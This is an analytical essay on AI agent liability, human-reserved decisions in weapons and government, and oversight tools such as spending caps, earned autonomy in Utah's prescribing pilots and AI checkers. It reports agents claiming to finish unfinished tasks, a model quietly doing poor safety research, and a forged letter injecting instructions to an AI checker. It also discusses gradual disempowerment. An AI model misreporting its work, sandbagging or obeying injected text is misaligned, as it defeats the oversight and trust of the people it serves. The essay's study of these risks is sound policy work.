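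Suppose the vendor's agents make 10 million payments a year, and one in 100,000 sends €40,000 to a fraudster. That is 100 frauds and €4 million in losses. An automatic check would cost the vendor €1 million a year and stop half of the frauds, preventing €2 million in losses. If the vendor has to pay for every loss, it will add the check. If its contracts limit each claim to €12,000, the check saves it only €600,000, so it has no financial reason to add it unless customers will pay for it. The same happens if the vendor is fully liable but victims can prove only a third of their claims, because the check then saves it about €667,000.

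Strict liability can encourage more care than a fault-based rule. Under a fault-based rule, a vendor that adds the check may have done all the law requires, so the other 50 frauds cost it nothing. Under strict liability it pays for those too, so it has a reason to look for better safeguards or stop selling the agent for the riskiest uses. But the vendor also pays for losses it couldn't reasonably have prevented, which raises prices and might keep useful products off the market.

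Liability works less well when the harm could exceed everything the defendant owns. Suppose a developer with €50 million in assets runs a one-in-1,000 risk each year of causing €10 billion of harm. The expected harm is €10 million a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for €1 million is worthwhile for society. But the developer can't lose more than €50 million, so its expected loss is only €50,000 a year, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. More capable agents may make this worse by increasing the damage a small company can do. Ohio's bill would let victims pursue a parent company that deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying, but this wouldn't help against a developer that isn't rich enough to cover the harm.

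The threat of liability is also weak when victims can't prove who caused the harm, or when each loses too little to be worth a lawsuit. Compensation can fully repay a supplier, but it can't undo a patient's death. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no working courts, or nobody left to sue.

Compulsory insurance partly solves the problem of limited assets. If the law required the developer in the example to carry €2 billion of cover, the insurer would expect to pay out €2 million a year on average and would charge at least that much. The €1 million safeguard would then pay for itself, provided the insurer could verify that it worked and reduced the premium accordingly. Without such checks, insurance could make the developer less careful, because the insurer would pay for its accidents.

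Insurance can also pay victims before anyone settles who was at fault. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Under a similar rule for payment agents, the supplier would not have to wait out a long dispute between the company and its vendor.

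Insurers would find the risks of highly capable agents much harder to price than those of cars, because they have little claims history and a single fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become uninsurable disasters, so that developers pay something for the larger risk while they still can. His proposal works only if a smaller accident happens first and the court can estimate how much worse it could have been.

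Nuclear power has a similar problem. Many countries make plant operators strictly liable and require them to carry insurance, but also cap what they must pay, because no insurer could cover the worst accident. Governments therefore also license operators and inspect reactors while they run, rather than relying only on the threat of lawsuits to keep them safe.

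## Decisions kept for people however capable the machine

Licensing, inspection and liability aim to make dangerous work safer. If a machine did the work more safely than any person, safety would be no reason to keep the person. Some people want a different kind of limit, which reserves certain decisions for people even if a machine would decide better. Their examples include sentencing a defendant, ordering an air strike, launching a nuclear weapon and passing a law. Hardly anyone would insist on principle that the clerk approve invoices if the agent caught more frauds at lower cost.

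The main reasons to reserve a decision for people are that some errors are too grave to risk, that the person affected has a claim to a human judge, and that a society has a claim to govern itself. These reasons support different rules, and only some of those rules would still hold if machines became much better.

### Grave errors

When Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, it insisted that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for full autonomy and that people should make the final decision to use force, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. The first reason no longer applies once the machine is more reliable than the person.

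It's hard to know whether a machine is reliable enough to make very rare decisions. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that it errs less than once in a million decisions therefore takes about three million flawless trials in realistic conditions. Nuclear crises are far too rare to provide that many trials, and a simulated crisis tests only what its designers thought of.

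Nobody has measured people's error rates in such crises either. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. He was right, but others have been wrong with better information. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded.

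Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in close combat, because he thinks AI matches patterns and can't judge intent. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he writes that AI might have changed the outcome that day by flagging contradictions in what he was told, so his story is better evidence for giving commanders AI than for trusting their judgement without it. It's also an example of a person answering for a decision, since he immediately told his commander that he was responsible.

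Suppose a person would wrongly order a launch in one false alarm out of 1,000, and a machine in one out of 10,000. Leaving the decision to the person alone would then be ten times as dangerous as leaving it to the machine. If a launch required both to agree, and their errors were independent, the rate would fall to one in 10 million. It would fall much less if both relied on the same faulty satellite. The gravity of an error is therefore a good reason to require a person's approval, but a poor reason to treat that approval as enough. This holds only where wrongly failing to act does less harm than wrongly acting.

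### A human judge

A defendant might want a human judge even knowing that software makes fewer mistakes. A human judge knows what it means to lose ten years of life, and has to listen to the defendant and answer for the sentence.

This could do serious harm. If human judges wrongly convicted 3% of innocent defendants and software 1%, then among 1,000 innocent defendants, 20 more would be convicted because the judges were human, which would be hard to justify to them. Letting each defendant choose between a human judge and software would avoid much of the problem. The right to human intervention in European data protection law is a bit like this, because the person affected can decide whether to use it.

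A person targeted by a weapon has no choice in the matter and can't argue their case. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). If people are entitled to be judged by a human, that could justify treating weapons aimed at people differently from those aimed at missiles. But people targeted by a human artillery crew 20 kilometres away can't argue their case either.

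### Self-government

People have a claim to govern themselves even if machines make fewer errors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes. Supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but thinks people shouldn't give up self-determination even if it is true. He thinks the same reasoning "applies word for word against governance by AI."

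Democracies delegate many decisions. Central banks set interest rates, and in many countries judges can strike down laws. But a legislature can change a central bank's mandate, and new judges eventually replace the old ones. The claim to self-government is therefore an objection to irreversible delegation. It applies even if a majority votes for the delegation, because an irreversible vote would also bind people not yet born.

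### The dispute of November 2026

Amodei wrote his post during a public argument among AI companies. Earlier in November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that a cure for cancer in exchange for "all agency and control and voice in the future" was a terrible sales pitch, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI, though neither he nor Altman named Anthropic.

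Three days later, the news site Axios reported that some people at Anthropic took a different view. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's sources described a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and should do so safely instead of fighting to keep control. Anthropic disputed this, saying that Amodei has consistently supported human oversight and that the company trains Claude to preserve human control.

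Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He considers AI governing society a terrible idea, but his views on AI completing tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, are "more mixed", Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’*. He expects automating such tasks to save many lives, but lists job losses and loss of control among the risks. Axios stood by its report, according to Newsweek.

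The report and the denial can both be true, because a chief executive can reject a view that some of his employees hold. Outsiders can't tell how many do, since Axios relied on people familiar with internal discussions.

Some of Amodei's earlier remarks are harder to reconcile with his distinction. In February he told *The New York Times* that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. This fits the distinction if he meant tasks like emergency braking, where a person is too slow, but less well if he also meant choosing which patient gets a scarce organ, which is partly a decision about values. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would become leaders and order people around. This was a prediction and not necessarily an endorsement, but giving orders is closer to governing than to driving a car. *The Straits Times* notes that his post didn't address his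 previous remarks.

Wang opposes a handover, but Nash quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people. He can oppose a handover without knowing how to prevent it. Amodei complained about rivals who repeat that AI should be "just a tool" but whose products are no different. All three companies have a commercial interest in seeming more trustworthy than the others.

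### Whether delegated tasks add up to delegated government

The three executives mostly agree on who should govern. It's less clear whether Amodei's distinction would still hold once AI did most of the tasks of governing.

Suppose a housing ministry uses AI to forecast demand, summarise 40,000 public comments, draft three versions of a rent law and estimate the effects of each. The minister picks one and parliament passes it. People made every official decision, but the AI chose which comments to treat as typical and which versions of the law to draft. Wiener's enslaved philosopher, who told his master what orders to give, had similar power.

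In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society through many such steps, without any AI rebelling. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, but also because institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, refuse orders or leave.

If AI does this work better and more cheaply, each company or ministry has a reason to switch, and those that refuse fall behind. Eventually a state might raise revenue and enforce its laws without relying on most of its citizens. They could still vote, but they would have lost their other means of influencing the state. Losses in one area would also spread to others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence laws and culture, weakening the opposition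 that might have slowed the process.

One reply is that people don't have to be useful to keep political power. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, but many democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway stayed democratic even though oil revenue made its government less dependent on taxpayers. If AI systems do what their users want, they could also help citizens notice that they are losing influence and organise to stop it. Amodei has proposed a similar use, in which AI helps citizens find common ground and people still make the decisions.

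This reply is stronger evidence that disempowerment isn't inevitable than that it's unlikely. Pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its citizens to work. No country has ever run without the labour of most of its people, so history offers no close test of the argument. It remains a plausible account of how things could go wrong, but it doesn't describe a measured trend.

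Delegating tasks to an AI can amount to handing over government if people lose the ability to take those tasks back. A parliament that rejects the AI's drafts needs staff who can write others, and a minister who switches the system off needs officials who still know how to do its work. Dependence on the AI differs from dependence on electricity because the AI can influence which laws a ministry drafts. The power company has no such influence, so it doesn't govern the ministry even though the ministry can't run without it.

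Amodei thinks no single decision-maker should settle how much autonomy AI gets, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*. He would spread these decisions among governments, companies, individuals and society. This would make it harder for one company to hand over power on everyone's behalf, but it wouldn't do much about the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which thousands of organizations each make a sensible choice and nobody is responsible for the combined result.

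AI research is already a difficult case for the distinction between tasks and decisions. Writing code is a task, and Claude made over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to the company's stock market filing. Those contributions help produce the next Claude. Amodei doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. He accepts that limits may be necessary but hasn't specified where they should be.

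### Human judgement in American weapons policy

Governments have gone furthest towards reserving decisions for people in their rules on weapons. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy an autonomous weapon, but it can then operate on its own. Nobody has to approve each target. The appropriate level of human judgement can also vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, according to a US government statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2024).

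In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon cited the directive and claimed that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. That may be true of current practice, but the directive doesn't require it. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that the human judgement rule also covers fully autonomous weapons.

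The directive binds the department's staff, but the department can rewrite it. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

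A statute would be harder to change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Xiaodon Liang, Arms Control Association, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June, which has no legal force unless Congress passes it. The draft would require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and operators to be able to supervise, stop and manually control them if something fails. The committee also wants the military to "maximize uses" of the technology, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that would have to test it.

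Softer guidance seems to have a limited effect. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six principles for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a later survey by Congress's watchdog of officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample was small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

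### Rivalry and the UN talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties, is the main forum for international rules on autonomous weapons. At its review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, states agreed to develop an instrument over the next two years. The expert group developing it will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity to start negotiating a binding agreement immediately.

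Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. In October, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, but such resolutions don't create binding law.

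The general laws of war bind states whatever weapon they use. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians and must not cause disproportionate civilian harm. These laws don't expressly require a person to choose each target, but a new treaty could add that requirement.

Countries also have reason to doubt that rivals would keep to a treaty. An inspector can count missiles, but a software update could allow a drone that had needed an operator's approval to attack by itself. A country that still required approval would have trouble confirming that its rivals did too.

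A revision of American doctrine on choosing targets, approved in April 2026 and reviewed by Bloomberg, says faster warfare and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It contrasts current systems, in which a person initiates actions, with future ones in which AI initiates them and a person monitors. It also warns against relying too much on AI and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that in September the defence secretary ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027.

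Suppliers will also find it harder to impose their own limits. The June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or prevent its use.

### Nuclear launch

Governments have found it easier to promise that people will control nuclear launches. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. These are political commitments, which a later government can abandon. The Senate committee's draft would go further in the United States by prohibiting the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

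| Rule or statement | What it reserves for people | Whether it is binding |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate judgement over the use of force, but not approval of each target | Yes, within the department, which can revise it |
| The Pentagon's 2021 memo on responsible AI | Oversight and monitoring | No, it is guidance |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | Judgement over the use of force, and the decision to launch nuclear weapons | Only if Congress passes it |
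| Geneva agreement, November 2026 | Nothing yet | It starts two years of work, and the result may not be binding |
| Nuclear statements of 2022 and 2024 | Control over the use of nuclear weapons | No, they are political commitments |

The decision to launch nuclear weapons is also under time pressure. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes less. After the military has detected and assessed an attack, a president might have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles land.

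A country needs to decide quickly whether to retaliate only if it fears losing its weapons or leaders in the attack. If its missile submarines are likely to survive, it can wait for the facts and still retaliate, so it gives up little by leaving the decision to people. If a rival learned to track the submarines, waiting would become riskier, and leaders might be tempted to automate part of the response even if they had promised not to.

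Reserving the launch decision for people also allows extensive use of AI in the steps before it. The Senate draft doesn't include the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill. A president with eight minutes to decide and a screen showing a 97% probability of attack would formally make the decision, but the system that calculated that probability would have had most of the influence over it.

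### When the machine selects the options

In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, a targeting system running Claude helped generate and prioritise targets. The widely cited figure of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours means an average of one strike about every 86 seconds. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* treats this interval as the time available for each decision, but ten teams working in parallel could each have spent over 14 minutes on a target, and some of the review may have happened before the war. One can work out from the strike rate how many reviewers such a pace requires, but not how carefully anyone decided.

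The software can also determine which options a commander ever sees, a problem the essay raises that more time wouldn't solve. Suppose the software assesses 500 possible targets and presents 20, and an officer studies those carefully and rejects four. The officer has exercised judgement over only those 20, because the software had already ruled out the other 480. Under the directive's definitions, a weapon has a human in the loop if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and picking from the software's list seems to satisfy this. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

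A list of targets can also leave out the reasons not to strike. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it's a good idea. The essay describes a hypothetical enemy commander, responsible for many deaths, whom the military could lawfully kill. He is also in secret talks about a ceasefire, which his death would almost certainly end, and he is about to move. Software that ranked targets by military value might put him first, and an officer who knew only what was on the list would have no reason to object.

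So a person's decision is real only if a different judgement would have changed the result and the person had what they needed to reach that judgement. The officer needs enough time, some information that didn't come through the targeting software, and the authority to ask what the software left out or to strike nothing at all. Ramos had the authority to hold fire, but all his sources were wrong in the same way. The software might help by searching for evidence against its own recommendations, although an officer would still need some way to tell whether it had searched properly.

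All of this takes time, so a military that wants to act at machine speed has to have people make broader decisions than the choice of each target. With automated air defences, people already set narrow limits in advance, and the system then completes each engagement alone. A ship's captain who switches on such a system for 20 minutes on the open ocean can predict fairly well what it will shoot at. A commander who releases a swarm of drones to hunt fighters in a city for three days has also assessed the situation and decided to deploy the weapon, but can't make a similar prediction.

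## Limits set in advance and checks done by other machines

When an agent acts too often or too fast for anyone to approve each action, people can set limits in advance, give the agent more freedom as it builds a good record, or have another machine check its work. Some lawyers also want agents to check whether an action is legal before taking it. People still make decisions under these arrangements, but mostly before or after the agent acts.

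### Limits on the invoice agent

A faulty agent that sends 300 payments a minute, averaging €1,000 each, would send €600,000 in the two minutes the manager needs to react. If the bank refuses to send more than €100,000 a day on the agent's instructions, the payments stop after 20 seconds. The cap works at any speed because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the fault.

A limit on single payments gives much less protection than a limit on total spending. An agent that can send up to €5,000 at a time can still send €40,000 in eight payments, so the company also needs a cap on the total for each supplier. Caps can also delay legitimate payments. If the daily cap is €100,000 and honest invoices come to €130,000, someone has to release the last €30,000 or some suppliers must wait.

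The company can also restrict the agent's access. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its current task requires. The agent needs to read invoices and pay accounts on an approved list, but not to add accounts to that list, see salaries or edit its own limits. If the company hadn't let the agent change bank details, it couldn't have paid the fraudster, however convincing the letter was.

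A delay can make some steps easier to reverse. When new bank details arrive, the software could notify the supplier at its old address and wait five days before paying the new account, which gives the real supplier a chance to object. The wait does almost no harm if the invoice isn't due for a month.

The company can also list acts that always need a person's approval. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, recommends human checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user specifies.

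| Kind of limit | Rule for the invoice agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | At most €100,000 a day in total, and €10,000 a week to any one supplier | Many small frauds stay under the caps |
| Restricted access | The agent can pay approved accounts but can't add or change one | A clerk adds the fraudster's account |
| Reversible steps | The software notifies the supplier's old address and waits five days before paying a new account | The fraudster also controls the old email address |
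| Acts that need a person | A clerk phones the supplier about new bank details, and approves any invoice for twice the usual amount | The clerk approves without phoning |

These rules could take less work than reviewing every payment. If five suppliers change their bank details in a week and each phone call takes 15 minutes, the clerk spends 75 minutes on calls. Reviewing 300 payments for 30 seconds each takes 150 minutes. As with approval, the rules are more reliable if the bank or separate software enforces them.

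### Anticipatory oversight

Limits like these can stop a single bad payment, but they can miss a harmful pattern in payments that are each acceptable. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* illustrates this with an agent that manages correspondence for the head of a research group. The agent handles dozens of messages an hour and has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a clash with another appointment. Over a week, though, it turns away students far more than anyone else, because they tend to ask at short notice. The head would object to this pattern, but no single refusal would reveal it to her.

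Approving every message herself would defeat the purpose of having the agent. The paper proposes that she instead oversee it by writing a "normative agenda" before the agent starts and revising that agenda as she learns what the agent does. The agenda states the agent's purposes, the boundaries of its authority, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions for handing a decision back to a person.

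For the invoice agent, the purpose might be to pay every supplier correctly and on time, and the boundaries would include the spending caps. One consideration might be that small suppliers depend on prompt payment. Without this consideration, the agent could always pay large suppliers first because they offer discounts, and it would break no rule. The agenda might also require the agent to alert the clerk if small suppliers' average wait passes 20 days.

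Considerations are useful because nobody can list every exception to a rule. The head of the research group may be happy for the agent to decline requests from journalists, but not one from an old collaborator who is writing as a journalist. She will often discover what she wants only by inspecting what the agent has done, so the agenda improves each time she uses it, inspects the results and revises it.

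For this to work, the agent has to respond to reasons as well as fixed rules, keep records that a person can realistically compare with the agenda, and adopt revisions promptly. The paper suggests that current agents don't really meet these conditions, citing live tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. Although it defends letting agents work alone, the paper concludes that companies should postpone using a high-risk agent if it needs this kind of oversight and can't yet support it.

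The paper also argues that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Readable records help the overseer detect anomalies, an agenda written as reasons helps them interpret the agent's output, and revisions and automatic handovers help them override or stop it. These cover four of the five abilities Article 14 lists, but the paper doesn't match any of its conditions to the other, awareness of automation bias. This omission is important because someone who reads an agent's records of its own work may trust them too readily.

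The legal argument is plausible but limited. The paper presents advance oversight as an addition to live intervention, so a company that writes an agenda would still have to keep the stop button. It is also unclear who has to write the agenda, because Article 14 binds the provider, while the deployer knows the suppliers and the work. The paper suggests that the deployer's separate duties under the Act could include writing the agenda, but leaves open whether doing so might modify a system so much that the deployer takes on the provider's duties.

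A company could also write an impressive agenda, hold a review every month and never change anything. The paper acknowledges that this is a danger and that inspection takes time and attention employers may not provide. An agent that makes 300 payments a minute produces 18,000 records an hour, so the overseer would have to rely on summaries, and someone would have to decide which patterns the summaries show.

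### Choosing how much autonomy to allow

A company still has to decide whether an agent should act or only give advice. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by a team at ExxonMobil, describes a procedure for deciding this. It grades what a system can do, from C1 to C5, and what the company allows it to do, from A1 to A5.

| Allowed level | Informal name | What people do | What the invoice agent might do |
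|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Carry out the work and call on the agent for single steps | Look up one order |
| A2 | Instructions on | Make the decisions and take the actions | Recommend which invoices to pay |
| A3 | Eyes on | Supervise actions, which must have approval, be reversible or have other safeguards | Pay invoices that the clerk approves |
| A4 | Mind on | Set goals and limits, and handle exceptions | Run the whole payment process within its caps |
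| A5 | Mind off | Set policies | Manage the company's cash, including when to borrow |

Capability sets the highest level the company can consider, so a C3 system can't go above A3. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. If even A1 is too risky, the company shouldn't use the system without redesigning it. The team expects most real systems to stay between A1 and A3.

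ExxonMobil sets the autonomy of two of its systems one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole job (C4), but the company supervises it at A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out multi-step tasks (C3) but only gives advice (A2), because engineers can't remove wrongly sized equipment from a well as easily as they correct a database.

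The first case also shows that an action is only reversible in practice if someone notices the mistake. The team describes the data repairs as reversible but warns that they could lower data quality without anyone noticing. Other systems might then use the bad data for weeks before anyone found the problem.

The procedure uses the company's existing questionnaires to decide whether a risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow the same steps and reach opposite answers. The organisation itself also decides how much accountability to accept, so the supplier who had to borrow money to pay wages might have no say.

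### Autonomy earned by a good record

A company can raise an agent's level of autonomy as it gathers evidence about the agent's performance. Researchers, AI companies and government bodies met in Singapore in May 2026, and the guidance on agents that followed recommends relaxing approval requirements only when an agent's performance supports it. Amazon's cloud division has also proposed that agents automatically lose autonomy when their software detects a security problem.

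Utah is testing this approach in medicine. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health, a New York start-up, has been prescribing acne treatments to adults in the state. It can choose from only eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the pilot excludes severe acne, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems. If the system's confidence is too low to recommend a treatment, it refers the patient to a physician.

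For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes this final check as weekly, while HealthDay reports a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

Nolla must notify the state of Utah of harmful reactions within 24 hours. It must also report how often its AI agrees with the reviewing physicians. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla responsible for monitoring the system and forbids it from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. The agreement also specifies that the state doesn't endorse the technology.

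Other Utah pilots tie a system's autonomy to its record in different ways. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that in an earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions, physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, so a good record with one class didn't give the system autonomy with another. HealthDay reports that two newer pilots, for refills and pelvic floor therapy, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, so reaching a certain number of patients isn't enough.

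Utah officials have since drafted a law on clinical AI for the state's 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that "meaningful review" under the draft requires a licensed professional to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Only the first 100 Nolla patients get a review that meets this definition. Later reviews can help the company find faults, but they happen too late to stop a bad prescription.

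### What a clean record can show

After n independent prescriptions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n for large n, as it is for military decisions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Reviewed cases with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10,000 cases |
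|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the record can't show that. The bounds also hold only if reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bounds double to 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500.

Nolla may not have a perfect record either. The company says its AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of internal test cases, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. At 96%, physicians would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions. If all four disagreements were failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3% to about 9%. But two doctors can reasonably choose different creams, so the state needs to know how many of the disagreements could have harmed someone.

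A short trial gives even less evidence about rare disasters. If a treatment causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 10,000, there is about a 95% chance that none of the first 500 patients will have one. This would be a serious worry for a drug that can stop the heart, but it is a modest one for acne creams, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

One in 100,000 of the invoice agent's payments is fraudulent, so a run of 500 payments has only a 0.5% chance of including a fraud. The run would show that the agent can handle ordinary invoices, but it would reveal almost nothing about how the agent responds to a forged letter. The company would learn more by planting forgeries. If the agent rejected 100 in a row, it would probably accept fewer than 3% of similar forgeries, though a fraudster might invent a different kind.

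A record can also go out of date. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser as hoping to treat patients from age 13. Results from 500 adults would be weak evidence about teenagers. They would also be weak evidence if the company replaced the underlying model, or if later patients had different skin tones from the early ones. The cases aren't fully independent either, since every patient uses the same software and one update could affect them all. A sensible rule would return the system to an earlier stage after any major change.

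Checking a sample can catch such problems, but not quickly. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a fault affects one in 200, so five patients a month get a bad prescription. A physician who checks a random 10% each month has about a 41% chance of seeing at least one bad prescription in the first month. After three months the chance is about 79%, but by then 15 patients have received bad prescriptions.

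### AI systems that check other AI systems

Physicians check a sample because they don't have time to check everything, but another AI system might be able to check it all. In AI-assisted oversight, one system examines what another proposes to do, lets routine actions through, and blocks the others or refers them to a person. The approach has had some success with coding agents, where an automated classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for human testers.

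Suppose a checker examines 100,000 payments, one of which is fraudulent, and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, leaving the clerk about 1,000 to review. At 30 seconds each, this takes a little over eight hours, compared with 833 hours for all 100,000. But at most one of the flagged payments is fraudulent, so the clerk may again start to approve them by habit. If the checker flags 89% of frauds and the clerk recognises half of those, together they stop about 45% of all frauds.

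People still have to decide what the checker looks for, how many legitimate payments it may delay to catch a fraud, what happens to a flagged payment, and whether to keep using the agent after a serious failure.

The checker can also be wrong. Suppose fraudsters send 100 forged letters and the agent accepts 20. If the checker misses 10% of forgeries and its errors are unrelated to the agent's, about two letters get past both. If the checker is a copy of the same model, it may accept nearly all 20 for the same reasons. A fraudster could also add text to the letter that instructs any AI system reading it to approve the change, which might mislead both the agent and the checker.

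Adding a third model to check the second doesn't solve this, because someone would then have to check the third. The chain of checks has to end with something people can trust without another model checking it. In mathematics, that can be a small program that verifies each step of a proof. For payments, it could be the bank's daily cap, a phone call to the supplier, or regular tests with planted forgeries. The company can also choose a checker from a different developer and prevent the agent from altering it.

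This problem may get harder as models improve. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee. In November OpenAI reported that one of its models had done poor work on some safety research without disclosing it. AI companies increasingly use AI to test and supervise other AI, so a model that did poor work on one of these checkers could weaken the oversight of every system it examines.

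### Agents that refuse to break the law

Companies write most of the limits described so far, and those limits might allow an agent to do something illegal. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for order them to. An official who wants to do something illegal usually needs staff to go along with it, and some may refuse. The paper warns that replacing those staff with agents that carry out any order would remove that obstacle.

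Earlier proposals involved translating a small number of laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think developers can now cover far more of the law, because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal text. They would also place legal duties directly on AI agents, which would not require giving the agents rights.

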